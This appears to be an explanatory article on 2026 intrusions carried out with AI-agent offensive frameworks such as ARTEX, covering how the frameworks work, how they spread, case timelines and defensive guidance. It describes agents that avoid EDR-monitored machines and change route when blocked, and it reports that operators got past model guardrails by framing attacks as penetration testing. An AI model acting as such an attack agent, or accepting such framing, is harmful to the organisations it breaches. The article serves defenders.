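# Mandiant and Google's guidance on responding to intrusions run by AI agents (ARTEX and similar frameworks)

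## What the guidance is and what it responds to

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) is a guide for organisations defending their networks against intruders who hand most of the work to AI agents. An agent is a language model running in a loop: it chooses an action, carries it out with a tool, receives the result and chooses again. An agentic offensive framework is software that uses such agents to carry out the stages of a break-in. One such framework, ARTEX, became available for anyone to download in July 2026, and criminals and spies were using it within weeks. Google published the guide on October 30, 2026. Its eight authors come from two Google units: Mandiant, the consultancy that companies call in after a break-in, and Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks attackers and reports on their methods.

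Mandiant and Google's guide offers "remediation guidance", meaning advice on stopping intruders, removing them and closing the openings they used. It responds to what it calls a "new paradigm of machine-speed intrusions". Agents plausibly work faster than people, but it is less clear that speed alone makes a new paradigm. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), from the US civilian cyber-security agency CISA, describes attackers' methods as unchanged. Google estimates that the guide takes about 35 minutes to read. This account draws directly on the guide's summary and opening lines, and on other publications' reports for the rest. Advice from other bodies appears under their names.

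### Google's reports before and after the guide

The guide's introduction starts from a report that Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) had published seven weeks earlier, on September 8. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: From Prompting to Autonomy* covered the second quarter of 2026. GTIG argued that the more advanced attackers had begun to move from asking a chatbot questions to giving agents whole sequences of work.

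SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an intrusion of this kind from before ARTEX existed. An actor who was probably after money broke into an organisation's cloud systems and built a framework there from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt, a set of agent instructions and some text files that served as playbooks. The agents scanned for targets, fixed their own errors and changed network addresses with no operator at hand, and they collected thousands of credentials in under six hours. According to CyberInsider, a security news site, GTIG's researchers saw no new hacking technique in this, but were struck by how quickly and independently the agents combined known ones. Attackers who use ARTEX don't have to assemble a framework themselves, as this one did.

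GTIG also described a limit to its findings in September, which two news accounts report differently. SiliconANGLE says GTIG had seen no fully autonomous attack pipelines in real use. CyberInsider says only that GTIG had seen none that find and exploit zero-day flaws (ones the software's maker does not yet know about) from end to end without a person. Ten weeks later, on November 16, GTIG published another *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that GTIG and Mandiant had by then found a framework exploiting patched flaws without human input. These flaws already have a fix, so the victims are organisations that have not installed it. This finding means the September limit no longer holds as SiliconANGLE reported it, but it is consistent with CyberInsider's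 narrower account.

### How an agentic offensive framework works

*ARTEX and beyond* (2026), from Cisco Talos, the threat-research arm of the network company Cisco, describes the design of ARTEX. A human operator names a target and an objective in ordinary language. A planner agent then breaks the objective into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with security tools. The framework uses a shared graph, which stores items and the links between them, to record the systems the agents find, what they learn about those systems and the progress of each task.

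The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a November 13 notice to US organisations, gives much the same account, in which specialised agents turn a general goal into machine commands. Both the FBI and CISA call these "super intelligence (SI) agents". The label can mislead, because the models the FBI lists behind them are commercial and open-weight language models that anyone can use.

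The shared graph lets the planner turn one worker's finding into a task for another. Suppose a worker finds a password on a supplier's forgotten web portal. That worker has no use for it, but the planner can assign another to try it elsewhere. The FBI observes that ARTEX is good at finding such neglected places: partner portals, the servers behind mobile apps, old services, and applications that different business units built for themselves. A human team could find them too, but would have to decide that they were worth the hours.

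The graph also lets the planner choose another route when one is blocked. Trent (2026), in *ARTEX at Scale*, summarises the research behind *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), a study by the security company CrowdStrike of a group that it links to China. The group's agents shared state, switched paths when blocked, and avoided machines that ran endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that records a computer's activity and can disconnect it from the network. A security team that closes an alert because the block worked may therefore do so just as the planner assigns the next task.

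How much a person still does in these intrusions is less settled than the word "autonomous" implies. The FBI describes minimal human involvement once the operator has set the objective. Trent, writing about the same software, describes a human operator directing a hierarchy of agents, which suggests a more active role. Cisco Talos reports "full automation of the attack chain" by frameworks of this kind, but the same advisory lists autonomous lateral movement (going from one compromised system to others in the same network) and autonomous data theft among the developments that will "most likely" come next. The FBI already lists attempts at lateral movement among observed ARTEX activity, including some that endpoint protection stopped. These writers probably mean different parts of an intrusion when they refer to the whole chain. It seems safe to say that agents do most of the steps, while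 a person chooses the targets and sometimes corrects the course.

ARTEX has no language model of its own. Vehent (2026), in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, calls it an orchestration layer that supplies the planner's and workers' roles, the connections to tools and the shared record, and drives whichever model the operator connects. ARTEX also comes without command-and-control software, which lets an attacker operate a compromised machine remotely, but an operator can add any tool that supports the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. Cisco Talos says this is why its researchers keep finding ARTEX on servers next to separate remote-control and phishing programs. All of this is on the attacker's side. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) points out that a victim's machine holds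 no copy of ARTEX, only traces of what the agents did.

The "friends" in Google's title could refer to several frameworks. CISA names Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI alongside ARTEX. Cisco Talos, which found more than 700 reachable copies of PentAGI, also describes Hephaestus, which an operator can run entirely from the messaging app Telegram.

### ARTEX's release, withdrawal and spread

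A developer using the pseudonym Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub, the main public code-sharing site, in July 2026. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) gives the date as July 26 and adds that the tool's documentation cited Cairn as a design reference. The FBI relays an estimate that ARTEX received 1,500 to 2,000 GitHub stars (users' bookmarks) within ten weeks. That is a respectable but not extraordinary number for a specialist tool, and an earlier asset-scanning project from the same account has more than 2,000.

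The FBI says malicious use of ARTEX began no later than August. The developer, Autumn-27, made the repository unavailable on October 8, after reports of attacks on South Korean financial institutions and others. In a statement that day, quoted by YAC News, Autumn-27 denied any connection to the attacks and said that ARTEX was for learning, research and authorised testing, and that the project would become closed source and receive no more updates.

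By then other people had copies. The FBI lists forks (duplicates made by other GitHub users), localised versions, archived copies and a commercial edition, ARTEX PRO. According to YAC News, the security company ReversingLabs examined 184 compiled samples and sorted them into 11 families with the same core, some under new names. At least one copy contained a backdoor, a hidden way in that gave outsiders control of the computer running it. An independent researcher disclosed the backdoor, which was in a ready-to-run package on the software registry Docker Hub that users had downloaded about 9,000 times. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, drew on that disclosure for a research note in November. The Alliance knew of no public report that anyone had exploited the backdoor, but a company whose own testers tried ARTEX that autumn has reason to check which build they used.

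Operators host ARTEX's web console themselves, and many leave it open to the internet, so researchers can count the copies in use. In *ARTEX*, Lake (2026) reported 1,465 such hosts on November 5 for Censys, a company that scans the internet. The FBI's figure for early November is over 1,600. A month later, The Hacker News reported that the security company Intezer had found 8,427 consoles between June 1 and November 24, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal.

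These figures are closer than they look. Intezer's total counts every console its researchers saw in almost six months, but the median console stayed reachable for only eight days. About 4,200 consoles were online in the last week of the data, which is a better figure to compare with the FBI's number from earlier in the month, though still more than double it. Intezer's researchers counted addresses, so a console that moved to a new server counts twice, and many consoles belong to researchers and to companies' own test teams. But scans can't reach consoles behind firewalls, so the FBI expects the true number of deployments to be much higher.

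ARTEX spread faster after its author withdrew the repository. New consoles went from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the withdrawal. An English translation that appeared the same day had nearly 18,500 stars by November 24, about ten times the estimate for the original. The Hacker News presents this growth as a takedown that backfired, but the first widely reported attacks came in the same weeks, and the publicity would have sent people looking for ARTEX anyway. The figures do not separate the two causes. Defenders do not need to separate them, because the tool remained available either way.

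### Why closing accounts does little

AI companies have often acted against misuse by closing the accounts of the people responsible, which worked because the attackers were their customers. Vehent lists the better-known cases: Microsoft and OpenAI disabled the accounts of five state-affiliated groups in February 2024, OpenAI reported disrupting more than forty malicious networks by October 2025, and Anthropic shut down a Chinese state-sponsored campaign in which the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic has since analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

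Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters. Operators who run one on their own hardware have no account to lose, and no company sees their prompts. Vehent reports that the operators behind the Korean attacks used DeepSeek v4.1-flash as their main model, with GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in supporting roles. The FBI finds that DeepSeek's Flash models also dominate across the attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX that it has information on. It says this is because they are capable enough, cost little, and show no observable guardrails when the operator presents the job as penetration testing, the authorised break-ins that companies pay for.

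Cost matters more here than for a person typing questions. According to Trent, the agents in one intrusion used roughly 1.4 billion input tokens (the word fragments models read and write) for planning alone. At that volume, a cheap model can be the sensible choice even if it needs several attempts.

Vehent's argument needs a qualification, because an attacker who uses an open-weight model may not run it privately. The FBI describes ARTEX as connecting to external model providers, and CrowdStrike refers to DeepSeek and "another commercial LLM" in its campaign, so at least some operators seem to have paid a model provider. A provider could in principle have cut them off, but this would have hindered them little, since ARTEX works with many models and the operator can connect another. Some attackers already run models without a provider. SiliconANGLE reports that GTIG saw suspected activity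 by a China-linked group that ran open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into, which hid its prompts from commercial providers and let it use the victim's computing power.

Bans deny attackers the strongest models, and Anthropic used its 832 cases to improve the automated checks that look for dangerous use of Claude. But bans cannot protect an organisation from an operator with a downloaded model and a copy of ARTEX, so the organisation has to defend itself against such attacks.

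### What incident response involves

Incident response is the organised work of dealing with an intruder, and practitioners usually divide it into stages. The first is preparation, in which the organisation decides who may take which decisions, keeps backups, and writes playbooks, which set out who does what, and in which order, for a given kind of incident. Detection and analysis begin with a sign of trouble, often an alert from EDR or from a SIEM, a central system that collects logs from across the network. Analysts then work out whether the alert is real and how far the intruder has got. Containment means stopping the intruder from going further, for example by isolating a machine or ending a login session. Eviction, or eradication, means removing every means of access the intruder has gained. This is hard because one overlooked account is enough to let them back in. The organisation then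 restores its systems and afterwards reviews what went wrong. The stages overlap in practice, and investigators often discover during eviction that they have to contain something else.

The order depends on a person having time to think between detection and containment. Cisco Talos warns that frameworks like ARTEX can work too fast for human operators "to identify, assess and react", so its researchers urge organisations to have a tested response plan and to use AI in their defence as well. The FBI calls the agents' traffic noisy and expects that it may well set off alerts. But once an alert arrives, a team has little time before the agents reach their objective.

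## How fast the reported intrusions ran

Microsoft reported that some intruders using ARTEX went from choosing a target to holding administrator rights in the target's cloud systems in less than three hours. Other published figures, such as six hours and eleven days, measure different things, including the time agents took to collect credentials and the length of a whole campaign. The evidence comes mainly from four cases, which differ in how the attackers got in, what they took, and how much is known about the person running the attack.

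### South Korean financial firms

Seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches between late September and early October 2026. Vehent identifies two entry points, a service for checking the progress of a loan and a mobile work system for staff. Both sent a record to anyone who supplied its identifier, because the server did not properly check whether that person was allowed to see it. Security testers have been reporting such flaws for about twenty years.

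According to Korean news reports that the security company ThreatBook compiled and Vehent summarises, the attackers looked for parts of the services that returned sensitive fields, swapped in different business identifiers to learn which were valid, and then repeated the queries in bulk. A short script could have sent the bulk queries just as fast as an agent. The agents probably contributed more earlier, by finding the neglected services and working out the pattern of the identifiers.

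The FBI says the attacks affected the personal information of about 67,000 people and describes them as financially motivated. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), published on October 7, does not identify the attacker. CrowdStrike's researchers recovered ARTEX configuration files and session histories from the operators' servers, which is good evidence that the attackers used the tool. Vehent does not describe what the operators did themselves and gives no elapsed time for any of the seven breaches.

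The missing time matters less here than in another kind of intrusion, because the attacker stole records with the first successful query. The firms had no chance to isolate a machine or revoke a login before that loss. They could only limit how many more records they lost.

### The ConnectWise Cloud Backup compromise

ConnectWise makes IT management software, and its Cloud Backup service connects to customers' Microsoft 365 environments. In October 2026 intruders used that connection to reach the customers. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to Storm-0940, Microsoft's name for a group aligned with the Chinese state. The group had been using ARTEX against hundreds of organisations since at least September.

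Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, reports that in the four days to October 14, the group tried to get into 327 accounts at eight organisations by password spraying, which means trying common passwords against many accounts. The attempt failed. Microsoft counted more than 151,000 failed sign-ins, with a peak of 2,900 a minute. The average over the four days was about 26 a minute, so the agents must have worked in short bursts or gone slowly most of the time.

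On October 15 the group turned to ConnectWise. Its agents signed in to customers' tenants (each organisation's separate area of Microsoft's cloud) as the Cloud Backup application, which the customers already trusted. An application signs in with its own credential, so nobody had to type a password or approve a phone prompt. Kapko does not explain how the group obtained the application's identity. In some tenants the agents then explored the directory of users and groups. They also changed application credentials so they could return, and altered identities, groups and privileged roles.

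ConnectWise shut services down on Saturday, October 17, about two days after the group turned to it. That is not slow for a supplier taking down its own product, but it is many times longer than the agents needed in Storm-0940's faster intrusions. ConnectWise began restoring services in phases on October 21 and advised customers to keep their connections disabled in the meantime.

The number of customers the intruders compromised is unknown. Sources cite a figure of 2,250 tenants but differ on what it counts. Microsoft wrote that Storm-0940 used ARTEX to "reach" more than 2,250 tenants. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Links ConnectWise Cloud Backup Compromise to AI-Assisted Attacks* (2026) describes attempted sign-ins at that many, while the FBI writes that the compromise "enabled access" to them. Microsoft, which has the sign-in records, gave no count of compromised customers and cautioned that a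 successful sign-in does not necessarily mean that the group opened or stole any data. The safest reading is that the agents tried more than 2,250 tenants and got further in some of them.

The rate of 2,900 a minute has a similar problem, because Kapko quotes it from Microsoft twice, once for the peak of the failed password spraying and once for the sign-ins through ConnectWise. The two peaks may have been equal, or Microsoft may have reused one measurement in its summary of the whole campaign. If the rate applies to ConnectWise, the agents could have tried all 2,250 tenants once in under a minute.

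Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, reports that in multiple instances the group took less than three hours to get from initial targeting to privileged access. Microsoft added that most of the targeting failed. Greig applies the three-hour figure to the campaign since September, whereas Vehent mentions it while describing the ConnectWise compromise. The difference matters because an intruder who arrives as a trusted application may already hold broad rights, and so has less access left to gain than one who starts outside with none. Greig's reading seems more likely, since Microsoft's accompanying statement covers "many organizations" and all of the group's targeting.

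The FBI also gives a time of three hours, but it cites the same source for that figure as for the ConnectWise case, so the figure is probably Microsoft's. According to Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, Canadian cyber officials dealt with incidents in which less than three hours passed between the selection of a target and privileged access to its cloud systems. Their account is closer to a second observation because they worked on the incidents themselves, although they may have been handling part of the same campaign.

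Microsoft has not published any instructions from a human operator in this case, as far as Kapko and Greig report. The move to ConnectWise, a day after the password spraying failed, looks like a person's decision to change targets. But ARTEX's planner also chooses new routes when one is blocked, so the sequence alone is not enough to tell whether a person or the planner made the change.

### VAPOR PANDA's parallel intrusions

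The human operator's role is much clearer in CrowdStrike's study of VAPOR PANDA, because the group occasionally left its ARTEX controller exposed to the internet and CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents' work. According to Trent's description of the transcripts, the operator's instructions were written in Chinese, under a label meaning "human instruction" and with timestamps in China Standard Time. The operator stepped in at decision points, for example to tell the agents to extract administrators' passwords or list which machines ran security software, and the agents did the steps in between.

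In the intrusion at a global pharmaceutical company, the human operator told the agents to look for Windows machines without Falcon, CrowdStrike's EDR product. The agents would not have to defeat the software on a machine that lacked it. Giving this instruction required some knowledge of how defenders work.

The agents got in through old mistakes, such as servers that accepted login messages without checking their signatures and container management systems that gave full control to anyone who could connect. In another intrusion, the group had a 2022 export from a mail server, and the agents used its keys, which nobody had replaced, to forge an administrator's login token. At nine organisations, CrowdStrike confirmed activity after the break-in, including further reconnaissance and the installation of a backdoor called BLOODALCHEMY.

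Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that a China-linked group carried out extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, probably compromised a third, and got into an interior ministry in the Middle East. One engagement targeted 19 US organisations in industries including semiconductors, defence and nuclear power. Bot Mutiny notes that neither CrowdStrike nor BleepingComputer, which reported on the study, cites confirmation from a government or a victim.

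The reported figures for the campaign are more than 200 organisations, at least 14 countries and 11 days. The activity began on October 17 and CrowdStrike published on October 29, so the 11 days are probably how long its researchers had been watching when they wrote the study, and the group may well have continued afterwards. Two hundred organisations in 11 days is about 18 a day, which would be unremarkable for a program that only scans for vulnerable systems. The nine confirmed intrusions are more impressive because they involved sustained work inside several networks at once.

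The count of nine confirmed intrusions could be too low. Trent cites comments to the press that about 70 percent of the targets showed confirmed or moderate-confidence evidence of intrusion, which would be some 140 organisations. CrowdStrike gets most of its visibility from its own sensors, and these agents had orders to work where there were none. But some of the evidence consists of transcripts, and an agent can record a success that the victim's systems would not confirm. Nine is still the number to use for confirmed intrusions, but the true figure is somewhere above it.

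Trent also reports that the agents ran more than 1,500 commands an hour, while a person at a keyboard can run at most about 40. That makes the agents roughly 37 times as fast, but the comparison is between one person and many agents working in parallel. Trent also said that requests arrived as often as every ten seconds. A single stream at that pace would produce only 360 requests an hour, so either several streams ran at once or each request carried several commands. If the 1,500 commands were spread over ten victims, each would have seen about 150 an hour, or four times a person's pace. A single victim's security team would therefore face an intruder faster than a person, though perhaps not 37 times faster.

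### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

The fourth case is the cloud intrusion from GTIG's September report, in which the intruder left agents to collect credentials. SiliconANGLE adds that Mandiant's investigators traced the campaign and that the agents' traffic came from the victim's own network addresses, which made it look legitimate.

John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, said criminals had conducted "a mass exploitation campaign in just six hours". Together with the outgoing traffic, this suggests that the first organisation served as a base and that many of the credentials belonged to others, so the six hours may cover attacks on many organisations. SiliconANGLE does not say whether the six hours began with the break-in or when the agents started work. If they began when the agents started, the first victim had longer than six hours to notice an intruder, and the other organisations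 may have had far less.

A person seems to have made the initial break-in, possibly using tools that SiliconANGLE does not describe, and certainly prepared the playbooks. The agents carried out the rest of the intrusion. Of the four cases, this one has the clearest division between human preparation and execution by agents.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's guide starts from the same September report, which also covers extortion. Mandiant worked on several cases in which attackers stole AI models, source code and prompts from technology, healthcare and media companies. One healthcare company lost drug research to a group that threatened to publish it. SiliconANGLE gives no timings for these thefts and does not say agents carried them out, so they don't show how fast an agent-run extortion would be.

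### The timings beside Mandiant's figures for 2025

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), Mandiant's annual report on the break-ins it investigates, provides a baseline from before ARTEX. It summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations from 2025. The median dwell time, or how long an intruder was present before being detected, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage it was 122 days. Kutscher, who heads Mandiant's consulting business, did not regard 2025 as a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI.

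| What the clock measures | Case | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting to privileged access | Storm-0940's faster intrusions | Under 3 hours | Greig, quoting Microsoft |
| Targeting to privileged access | Incidents that Canadian officials handled | Under 3 hours | Greig |
| Foothold to theft | GTIG's cloud case | Under 6 hours (exact start unclear) | SiliconANGLE |
| Foothold to theft | South Korean financial firms | No time given | Vehent |
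| First attack to shutdown of the service | ConnectWise | About 2 days | Kapko |
| Length of campaign | Storm-0940's password spraying | 4 days | Kapko |
| Length of campaign | VAPOR PANDA | 11 days observed | Trent |
| Intrusion to detection | Mandiant's investigations in 2025 | Median 14 days | Kutscher |
| First access to hand-off | Criminal groups in 2025 | Median 22 seconds | Kutscher |

The 14-day figure is dwell time, which depends on the defender as much as on the intruder, so comparing it with three hours doesn't show that agents are a hundred times faster than people. Many intruders who went undetected for two weeks in 2025 may have had everything they wanted on the first afternoon. A proper comparison would need the time human teams took to get from targeting to privileged access, and none of Kutscher's headline figures measures that.

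A typical victim, which takes 14 days to notice an intruder, is too late whether the intruder needs three hours or three days. A faster attack makes a difference only to organisations that already detect intruders within hours. In 2025, just over half of the organisations in Mandiant's investigations found the first evidence of the intrusion themselves. The rest first learned of it from someone else, and would need better detection before a faster response could help them.

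One criminal group often breaks in and passes the access to another, which then steals data or installs ransomware. The median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group had begun to install the second group's preferred malware or remote connection during the initial infection. The groups became faster by organising themselves better, without needing AI agents. Kutscher was already advising security teams to treat routine malware alerts as signs of a second, more serious intrusion, and that advice also applies to ARTEX. However, the 22 seconds cover only the time until the second group can start work, while the three-hour figure runs until the intruder has privileged access.

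The three hours also start at the first targeting, when an organisation may have seen only routine scans and failed logins. An organisation that reacts only once someone is inside therefore has less than three hours, perhaps much less. Microsoft's threshold does not separate the time before the break-in from the time after it.

A spy who gets in within three hours may still want to stay for months, as the 122-day median for espionage suggests. Microsoft reported that Storm-0940 had achieved "privileged cloud persistence" at many organisations, meaning a way to remain or return with high-level rights. A security team that misses the first three hours of such an intrusion can still prevent most of the loss. The South Korean firms had no such chance, because the records were stolen as soon as the service returned them.

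### Which intrusions become public

Apart from the Canadian one, every timing from 2026 comes from a company that sells security products or services. Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Google have good access to evidence and reputations to protect, but they also choose which cases to publish, and a slow intrusion would be less interesting to report. Microsoft says that multiple intrusions were faster than the time it gives, but without a median or the number of slower intrusions, defenders can't use that figure to estimate how fast a typical one would be.

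The sample also depends on what each company can see. Microsoft sees sign-ins to its own cloud, so its cases concern cloud accounts. CrowdStrike got its best material on both the South Korean attackers and VAPOR PANDA from the attackers' own servers. More careful operators would not appear in that record, and they might work more slowly to avoid setting off alerts.

Failures are even harder to count, because a firm that blocks an attack has nothing to disclose and may never learn that ARTEX was behind it. Microsoft's statement that most of Storm-0940's targeting failed is therefore valuable, although Microsoft gave no success rate. VAPOR PANDA's success rate could be under 5 percent if only the nine confirmed intrusions count, or about 70 percent on the broader measure.

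The published cases are probably a small share of all such intrusions. The Hacker News reported more than 8,000 ARTEX consoles, and even if researchers and test teams ran most of them, the rest would far outnumber the campaigns described here. CISA has responded to "numerous" incidents involving agentic frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators, but a spokesperson declined to tell Greig how many federal agencies were affected. Incident-response firms told Reuters they had seen between 30 and 100 percent more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. That rise fits a wave of agent-run attacks, but the firms' figures do not separate them from other breaches.

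Geller (2026), in *Agentic AI frameworks push hacking threat to ‘inflection point,’ Google warns*, reports that one campaign used Cairn, another framework, against aerospace organisations. GTIG wrote of "greater operational velocity" in its November update, but Geller doesn't say how long the campaign took. Amazon described Chinese hackers who used Cairn to breach several universities in Asia and allegedly found a zero-day vulnerability in the process. If that is right, the agents did more than repeat old techniques quickly. Greig's summary doesn't say how long the breaches took either.

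Investigators often infer how much of the work humans did from an intrusion's speed. No person can type 2,900 passwords a minute, but ordinary password-spraying programs can send them at that rate without a language model. A high rate shows that the attack was automated, and attackers have used automation for decades. To show that agents made the decisions, investigators need records of those decisions, such as the VAPOR PANDA transcripts, in which a person was still giving orders.

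## Reducing what an agent can reach

An organisation that can't react within three hours can still reduce what an agent can find. CISA puts prevention first in its November 30 alert, which recommends five measures: limiting internet-facing systems, installing security updates promptly, adopting phishing-resistant login, giving each account only the rights it needs, and dividing networks into segments. CISA also refers defenders to Google's guide.

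This advice is already familiar to security teams. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) makes the same point in the title of its own advice, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The FBI's list of some fifteen ways ARTEX users first got into victims' systems supports this. Most are mistakes in web applications, and the rest are mainly weak or leaked passwords and misplaced trust in partners.

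It makes sense to begin by removing systems, since a removed system needs no patch, password or firewall rule. The order can vary, though, and a bank whose public service exposes customer records should fix that service first.

### Why forgotten systems now matter

Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues for "defensive minimalism", which means limiting what attackers can reach to the capabilities people need for their jobs. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) explains his reasoning. Skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they spent their time on valuable targets, and everyone else got only automated scans. These scans look for the same known flaws everywhere and miss details specific to one company, such as how its supplier portal numbers invoices.

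An agent can do that, and computing time is cheap enough to let it try. Roth expects agents to search custom applications, old APIs (interfaces through which programs request data), forgotten subdomains, the edit history of code repositories and archived copies of websites. Obscurity would then no longer protect anyone. Roth also doubts that better detection can compensate for this, because an alert may arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline takes an hour.

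The published cases support this argument better for obscure systems than for obscure organisations. The South Korean attackers got in through minor services, and the FBI's list of neglected applications fits this pattern. But most known victims are banks, ministries and large companies, which skilled people would have attacked anyway. Many of the ConnectWise customers were probably more ordinary targets, but the attackers reached them through one supplier and didn't need to study each one.

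However, businesses need many of these systems. *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (Ellis, 2026) gives the example of a Windows XP machine at an airport, running software that nobody has updated and that depends on a component older than the iPhone. Switching off such a machine could stop whatever relies on it, and replacing it requires a project, a budget and a committee's approval.

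Under Roth's definition that machine could stay, because organisations keep whatever people need. Settling who decides what is needed is harder, because almost every old portal has a department that would miss it, and that department rarely pays for a break-in. Money matters too. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving UK organisations with longstanding weaknesses that AI can find. Roth's case is strongest for systems with no known users. Organisations can often keep the others but take them off the internet. The airport machine, for example, presumably needs to connect to only a few other machines.

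### Inventory and removal

A team can only remove systems it knows about. In its December 5, 2026 announcement, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government*, the FBI asks organisations to list every internet-facing application, including the neglected ones that ARTEX is good at finding. The central IT department may not know about some of these. Domain records, cloud bills and an external scan will turn up systems that a questionnaire misses.

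Removing a system closes all its weaknesses, including those nobody has found. It is therefore the best answer to several entries in the FBI's list, such as web APIs that require no login and pages where anyone can upload a file. Where removal isn't feasible, CISA asks for compensating controls, which are other measures that lower the risk. One example is a separate login page in front of an old portal.

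Administrative consoles deserve early attention because the public never needs access to them. The FBI recommends restricting cloud consoles, backup platforms and the management pages of network devices to trusted networks or dedicated access paths. It also recommends turning off basic authentication (a plain username and password) for publishing and deployment where it isn't needed, because investigators have seen ARTEX users run commands through Kudu, the deployment service behind Microsoft's web hosting.

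To check the result, the team repeats the outside scan and compares it with the inventory. The work is unfinished if the scan finds anything that the inventory doesn't list. An entry without an owner is nearly as bad. Todd's *FBI ARTEX Alert* quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck, who wants a named owner for every internet-facing application and argues that flaws in a portal nobody owns don't get fixed.

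Removing a system sometimes breaks undocumented processes, such as a supplier's monthly upload. Blocking access for a few weeks before deleting anything makes mistakes easy to reverse, but that is too short to reveal that someone needs a system once a year.

### Patching by risk

CISA asks organisations to install updates promptly, starting with the highest-risk flaws, and offers its Binding Operational Directive 26-04 as a way to rank them. The FBI's December advice recommends removing the exposures that lie on paths to critical systems and sensitive data, rather than simply working down a list sorted by severity.

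Agents chain several minor misconfigurations to gain administrative control. Each flaw gets its own severity score, so every flaw in such a chain can rank low. A moderate flaw in a remote-access gateway may deserve attention before a critical one on an isolated laboratory machine.

The NCSC calls for faster patching than CISA does. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* describes the agency's advice as exposing less to the internet and patching within hours. The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* on December 1, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute. The test contained no planted flaw, so the models had to find their own way in. That result also favours taking systems off the internet over patching them, since no vendor can supply a fix for a flaw that only the attacker knows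 about.

Patching within hours has its own risks. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports warnings from former security officials that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime. There may also be more updates to install. According to The Record, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI uncovers old flaws in quick succession. Few organisations could test every update within hours. It seems reasonable to keep the hours-long deadline for internet-facing systems but install each update on one server before the rest. If a system can't be patched, CISA suggests considering its removal.

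Checking the version each system is running shows whether a fix has taken effect, because an update tool may report success on a server that still needs a restart.

Patching addresses fewer of the FBI's entries than its place in most checklists suggests. When the flaw is in a product the organisation bought, patching helps with authentication bypass and with command and SQL injection, in which an attacker's input reaches the server as a command or a database query. Todd counts SQL injection among the weaknesses that involve no unpatched product, which is slightly too strong, because commercial software has such flaws too. But Hogue-Spears is right that no vendor will ship a patch for a password "in code your own team wrote".

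### Authorisation on the server

Organisations have to fix flaws in their own applications themselves. The South Korean attackers exploited one such flaw, a missing check on who may see a record, which the FBI calls an insecure direct object reference.

For every sensitive query, Vehent asks that the server check who is making it, whether that person's role allows it, and whether the record belongs to them. These checks have to run on the server because an attacker controls everything on the client side. Hiding a button in the app from ordinary users offers no protection, since an agent can send the request without the app. Long random identifiers make records harder to guess, but without these checks the server still returns a record to anyone who obtains its identifier.

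These access checks are simple to test, and the tests are easy to automate. A tester creates two accounts, logs in to the first and requests the second account's records, then repeats the request without logging in. The server should refuse both requests. Hogue-Spears recommends running authentication and authorisation tests regularly, which matters because a developer can add an unprotected query to a well-protected application in any release.

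The work is slow, because someone has to review every query in every application, including old ones whose developers have left. It also tends to lock out legitimate users at first. Call-centre staff, for example, have to open other people's records, so they need a rule that allows this without letting them download the whole database.

Ownership checks don't help if an attacker can make the server run commands before it checks the user's identity. The FBI's list includes several such flaws, in which an application treats a visitor's input as instructions or fetches an address the visitor chose. Developers have to fix the code that handles the input, so the same round of tests should cover that code.

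### Exposed secrets

The FBI found administrator passwords written into the JavaScript that a website sends to every visitor's browser. The FBI also lists leaked credentials and stolen configuration files for VPNs, which connect remote staff to the internal network. Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust told Todd that ARTEX is mostly "logging in with keys it finds lying around".

An organisation that finds a password in its code has to rotate it, meaning issue a new one and make the old one stop working. Deleting it from the current code still leaves it in the repository's history and possibly in an archived copy of the website. Roth expects agents to search both, among other places. Signing keys need rotating too, as the old mail-server keys in the VAPOR PANDA case showed.

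Keys for AI services belong on the list too. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that Amazon found groups using ARTEX to steal credentials for AI models on a large scale. The groups then used the stolen keys to run models that searched for more credentials. A company that leaks such a key may be paying for attacks on others, and a spending limit on each key would at least cap the bill.

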